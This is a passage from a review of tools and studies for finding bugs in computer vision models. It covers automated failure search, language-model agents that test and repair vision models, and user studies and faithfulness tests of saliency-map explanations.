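Some newer tools automate parts of the search that participants found difficult. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision. The user describes a type of picture in words, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision finds matching pictures in a collection of five billion and runs the model on them. The user marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong, and AdaVision then searches for pictures similar to the failures. A language model, GPT-3 at the time, suggests other types of picture to try.

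The researchers tested AdaVision with 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field. In rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that did not adapt its searches. For example, they found that one model tended to detect a microwave in pictures of kitchen countertops. Training the model further on the failures raised its accuracy on new pictures in the problem groups from 72.6 to 91.2 percent, without lowering its overall accuracy.

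AdaVision therefore makes it much easier to build something like Apple's challenge sets. But a large collection of web pictures may contain few photographs like those a blind person would take at home. The user can substitute another collection, if one exists.

Later tools automate more of the search. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) generates a list of visual attributes for a task and looks for combinations on which the model often fails. It also predicts problem groups beyond the validation data. *GH-ESD* (2025), which describes a similar method, cautions that statistics may miss failures that are rare in the evaluation data, and that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete. It concludes that people will probably still have to contribute their own reasoning.

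*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a system that automates the two steps most of the Delft participants skipped. SAIA is a language model that plans and runs its own experiments on a vision model. It proposes a feature the vision model might rely on, generates or edits pictures with and without that feature, and compares the vision model's scores. If the scores don't fit the hypothesis, SAIA revises it and starts again.

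On 130 models with deliberately built-in dependencies, SAIA outperformed versions of itself that did not check their conclusions. It also found that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This could be dangerous in a car because people also cross the road elsewhere.

When either of two features was enough for the model to recognise an object, SAIA found both in 20 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent when the model needed both together. The researchers think SAIA stopped searching once it had found one. These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, and probably understate what current language models can do. SAIA also leaves the practitioner to decide whether the model's dependency on a feature is harmful.

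*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) presents a method that flags suspicious features without human inspection. It looks for features that a model relies on to recognise a class but that rarely appear with that class in a broad collection of pictures. It flagged a model's reliance on graffiti to recognise freight cars and on bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds. The method might miss the television fault, because televisions are common in living rooms.

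The most recent work extends automation to repair. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude Opus 5.5 agent vision models that might have been damaged in the move to a new system. For example, some received pictures with the colour channels in the wrong order, and others had weights stored in the wrong arrangement. The agent had to decide whether there was a fault, identify it and undo it by editing the weights. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 intact ones alone. The repair succeeded in 115 of the 124 runs where the agent's diagnosis was correct, and in none where it was wrong.

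An ordinary script, written afterwards with knowledge of the fault types, repaired 30 of 48 models, compared with the agent's 33. On five new types of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models, while the unchanged script repaired only 4. The agent was less reliable when a model had two faults at once, or when the agent had no trustworthy record of how the model's layers normally behave.

Unlike the faults in the room scenario, these are mostly conversion errors, which the Delft study excluded. The agent could repair them because the model had worked before it was converted. The room classifier had never learned from ordinary home photographs, so there was no earlier, sound version to restore. Someone would still have to collect pictures from its intended users.

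## Whether explanations of a model help to find its bugs

Participants in the 2023 interview study used almost no explanations other than saliency maps, but they used these maps for four purposes. One was to find data bugs. Participants looked at what a map highlighted in a mislabelled picture and considered what the training data lacked. Those with little experience thought only of this use. One participant doubted that it works well for pictures of rooms, because a table can belong in a kitchen or a dining room.

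Experts also checked for overfitting, paying more attention to the general look of the maps than to the marked objects. One took tiny marked regions as a sign of overfitting. Some participants looked through a random selection of maps as a final check before release. Balayn and colleagues report that most participants also used maps to show clients and coworkers why a model worked.

All four uses assume that the map marks what the model relied on. A mistake in this assumption is hardest to notice when the map is used to persuade, because a map that marks the oven will reassure a client whether or not the oven influenced the answer.

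### From single pictures to rules

A local explanation, such as a saliency map, accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many pictures. Either kind can consist of images or words. A list of the objects in a marked region is a local explanation in words, and a rule such as "cactus → gila woodpecker" is a global one.

The Delft group made its saliency maps with SmoothGrad. A basic saliency map shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the model's score for a class. Such maps tend to be speckled, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the picture and averages their maps.

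SECA, the group's own method, turns saliency maps into global explanations in four steps:

1. It takes a balanced random sample of test pictures from all classes and makes a saliency map for each.
2. Crowd workers, who do small tasks online, name what they see in the marked regions, such as "cactus" or "red crown".
3. SECA reconciles the workers' labels and enters them in a table of concepts for each picture.
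4. A program searches the table for concepts, or combinations of concepts, that often go with a particular predicted class.

Each rule comes with scores. Suppose the model labels 100 pictures as gila woodpeckers, a desert bird. Twenty of these pictures contain a cactus, and five of those 20 really show a gila woodpecker. The cactus rule then scores 20 percent for frequency and 25 percent for correctness, so a practitioner can see that the label is wrong in three out of four of these cactus pictures. Another score, typicality, measures how strongly a concept distinguishes one class from the others. It is high for "cactus" if cacti appear only with gila woodpeckers, and low for "wing", which appears with every species.

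The percentages can mislead when they rest on few pictures. If only two pictures contain a cactus and the model mislabels both, correctness is zero, but two pictures are little evidence of a pattern. The rules also record correlations between people's labels and the model's answers. A worker may write "cactus" where the model responds to the colour green. If a saliency map marks the wrong region, the workers label that region.

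### The 2022 probe study

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 practitioners a working interface with both kinds of explanation. They call it a design probe, a prototype for learning how people would use a technology. The scenario again involved an intern who had left, but this time participants examined a real model, which sorted pictures into ten species of bird.

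Clicking on a cell of the confusion matrix opened four columns of pictures with their saliency maps. For American goldfinches that the model had labelled as pine grosbeaks, the columns showed those errors, the reverse errors, and the correctly labelled pictures of both species. Other pages listed SECA's rules and the features an expert would use to recognise each species. A search page let participants look up a concept, but not remove it from a picture. To find out what the model would do without a cactus, they had to compare existing pictures with and without one, and those pictures could differ in other ways.

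The researchers created failures by choosing what the training and test pictures contained:

| | Explicit failure | Implicit failure |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant feature | Every gila woodpecker in the training data comes with a cactus, but some in the test data do not | Water goes with hooded mergansers in both the training and the test data |
| Incomplete feature | The training data shows red male pine grosbeaks, so the model mislabels yellow females | Monk parakeets are the only green birds, so the model needs nothing but the colour |

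They also hinted at a distribution shift between the intern's web pictures and the pictures that users would take.

Six participants had built at most one vision model, five had less than four years of experience with such models, and seven had more. Each session took an hour. Participants first explored the model on their own, and the researchers later raised four specific failures with them. Participants earned one point for identifying a bug and a fitting correction, and half a point for describing the bug well without a fitting correction.

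Participants averaged 3.5 bugs and corrections, and the best reached 7. The researchers judged two thirds of them successful. Many of the proposed corrections were specific. Five participants wanted to add classes, for example by separating male from female pine grosbeaks. Three suspected a problem with how the pictures were processed, such as a resolution too low to tell similar species apart. Nobody carried out the corrections, so the scores depend on the researchers' judgement of what would work.

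Many participants combined the two kinds of explanation. They learned from the rules that the model associated red with pine grosbeaks. But they had to look at the picture to see that the lighting had made one American goldfinch look reddish, because the rules did not cover brightness. Participants who started from a saliency map often checked their idea against the rules, and those who started from a rule checked it on a few pictures. In the 2023 interviews, most practitioners skipped such checks.

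Most of the highly experienced participants kept to saliency maps, while the others switched more freely between the two kinds of explanation. All but one of the 18 participants preferred images to words. Only half used the search page, although it was the most direct way to test an idea about a feature.

### What participants missed or misread

Participants did not think of implicit failures unless the researchers prompted them, except for some who found one while investigating a visible error. They often forgot that a model can be accurate on a species for a poor reason. The rules in the interface listed water for hooded mergansers, which was evidence of such a failure, but participants started with the wrong answers in the confusion matrix. The points for implicit failures therefore mostly measure how well people diagnose a problem after someone points it out.

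Some participants assumed the features in correctly labelled pictures must be relevant, and so dismissed the features in mislabelled pictures as irrelevant. They reconsidered when the researchers warned them. Others settled on a cause after looking at very few pictures. One decided early that the model relied too much on colour, then looked only for confirmation in other species. This participant did not ask which colours caused trouble, or look for other bugs.

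Few participants asked whether the explanations were accurate. Two wanted to know how the interface produced the saliency maps, and nobody considered that the marked pixels might be noisy. Four questioned the global explanations. One participant realised that a feature can separate two species without mattering much to the model overall, but then worried so much about side effects that they got little use from the interface.

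### A study without a comparison group

No participant worked on the bird classifier without explanations. A practitioner with only the confusion matrix, the pictures and the expert's list of features might also have noticed that the mislabelled grosbeaks were yellow. The average of 3.5 therefore shows that people can find bugs with this interface, but not how many they found because of the explanations.

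The researchers compare the sessions with 18 earlier interviews that had helped them design the interface. They found that people in the sessions made more precise corrections and checked hypotheses more thoroughly. But the people in the earlier interviews had only discussed a hypothetical room classifier, so the improvement could have come from having a real model and all its pictures.

Those interviews are similar in number and scenario to the ones in the 2023 interview study. Balayn describes the methods of both in the thesis but does not say whether the same people took part. Balayn writes that the thesis draws on more than 80 interviewees. That would be consistent with separate groups, since the two sets of room interviews, the 30 fairness interviews and the 18 probe sessions add up to 84.

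The researchers also left three highly experienced participants out of the plots of the results because each had found fewer than two bugs. Two did not want to debug by looking at features, and one cared only about unknown unknowns. It is unclear whether the average of 3.5 includes them. If it doesn't, the average for all 18 is about 3. The omission matters more for the comparison by experience. The researchers conclude that people with vision experience generally found more bugs, but the plots leave out three of the seven experts, the ones who did worst. Explanations may also be least useful to these people.

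Balayn and colleagues conclude that simple explanations can be very helpful in a good interface. They see no urgent need for more complex methods, which practitioners would find hard to use and might trust too much. They also oppose extensive automation, because it is sometimes unclear whether a feature is relevant. For example, Gila woodpeckers nest in cacti, so a cactus is evidence for the species, but it doesn't help to identify one at a garden feeder. In the thesis, Balayn is more reserved and calls diagnosis with the tool "not completely successful". Some users felt overwhelmed, avoided unfamiliar explanations or misread what they saw.

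A better interface can help with these problems, for example by making maps faster to compare. But it can't correct an inaccurate explanation of the model, which would still lead people to the wrong bug.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what influenced the model's answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes this from identifying what makes the answer correct. If a model recognises a woodpecker by the cactus in the image, an explanation that marks the beak is unfaithful, even though an expert would use the beak to identify the bird.

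One basic check for faithfulness is to replace the model's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything the model has learned. If the maps hardly change, they cannot be explaining the model. Another check is to train a model on shuffled labels and see whether its maps differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both checks and still be useless for a practical task such as debugging.

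Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested that task directly. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They then added the same signal to pictures of other classes and counted how often the model switched its prediction to the first class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85 percent of the time, and normal if less than 10 percent. Balayn and colleagues describe no such test for their bird classifier, so they had less direct evidence that it relied on the cactus.

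For each model, Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. For dog breeds, SmoothGrad's maps scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not, so a practitioner who saw the tag highlighted could hardly have told the two models apart. The difference was larger for hand X-rays, where the maps scored 0.66 with reliance on the tag and 0.53 without it. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

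They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
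|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how much a model's predictions depend on a concept the user chooses. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations is effective when the user doesn't know what to look for.

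The medians support a slightly milder conclusion. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. The explanations raised some doubt about the spurious model, but not enough to make people reject it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the case where the signal is unknown, and is also more favourable, concluding that some explanations may be effective.

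### Do saliency maps mark what is used or what is conspicuous?

Part of the reputation of saliency methods comes from a model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. A saliency method highlighted the tag, and researchers took this as evidence that the method had exposed the model's shortcut. The model is one of the standard examples in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

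Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this interpretation with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, they put a translucent watermark on 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures. In another, half of each had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal. A third had no watermarks. They trained models on each version and applied five saliency methods, including the one from the horse example, with the same settings.

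The models trained on the uneven version relied on the watermark. They scored 0.92 at telling cats from dogs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, on test pictures with the same uneven pattern. Their score fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The models trained on the even version scored about 0.89 on both sets.

The maps hardly differed between models, although a useful map should mark the watermark much more strongly for the models that relied on it. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, while what the model had learned about the watermark explained at most 3 percent. The maps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which does not use the model. When the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones, the methods gave the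 watermark much less importance.

The maps may be faithful in marking the watermark to some extent, even when the watermark carries no information. Models trained without watermarks did slightly worse on pictures that had them, so the watermark affected their answers. But this doesn't explain why the maps were so similar for models that depended on the watermark to such different degrees.

Clark and colleagues' result raises a problem for SECA, although they did not test SmoothGrad. If saliency maps mainly mark conspicuous objects, crowd workers will label conspicuous objects. The rule "cactus → gila woodpecker" could then appear because pictures of gila woodpeckers contain cacti, even if the model does not use them.

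Such a rule would still be useful for finding data bugs. A practitioner who learns that every picture of a gila woodpecker in the training data also shows a cactus has found a fault in the data, and can add pictures without cacti. Four participants in the probe study used the explanations as a starting point for examining the data. But the rule alone doesn't justify telling a client that the model relies on cacti, or that it doesn't. To establish either, someone has to remove the cactus from a picture and see whether the model's answer changes.

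Misleading explanations can also do harm. In experiments described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people studied a classifier's answers and then predicted its decisions on new pictures. A control group received uninformative explanations, in case seeing any explanation made people pay more attention. This group predicted less well, which suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The probe study had no such control group.

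### Newer kinds of explanation

Some recent methods use evidence from beyond the test image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a prediction back to specific regions of specific training images. This revealed that some models relied on small patches in the image, a reliance that conventional saliency methods had missed.

Others group local explanations into concepts, as SECA does. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) did this for sound recordings, in experiments that controlled whether the training data contained a misleading correlation. The method reliably revealed shortcuts, such as recognising applause by the laughter that accompanied it. A person still has to decide which concepts are suspicious.

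*DEXTER* (2025) generates images and descriptions of the features a vision model uses to recognize a class. For one model, it found that none of the five most important features for "dog sled" included a sled. In a user study, 100 people recruited online judged how well the generated images matched what the classifier focused on. They did not search for bugs, so the study does not show whether the method would help a practitioner find more of them.

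Another approach is to build models that classify pictures through concepts people can understand, so that a practitioner can remove a bad concept and retrain the model. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) includes a user study in which people mark the concepts that seem irrelevant. Participants are first told that such models take shortcuts, such as recognising wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo and colleagues gave people a similar warning. Most practitioners in the Delft studies did not look for such shortcuts until they were prompted.
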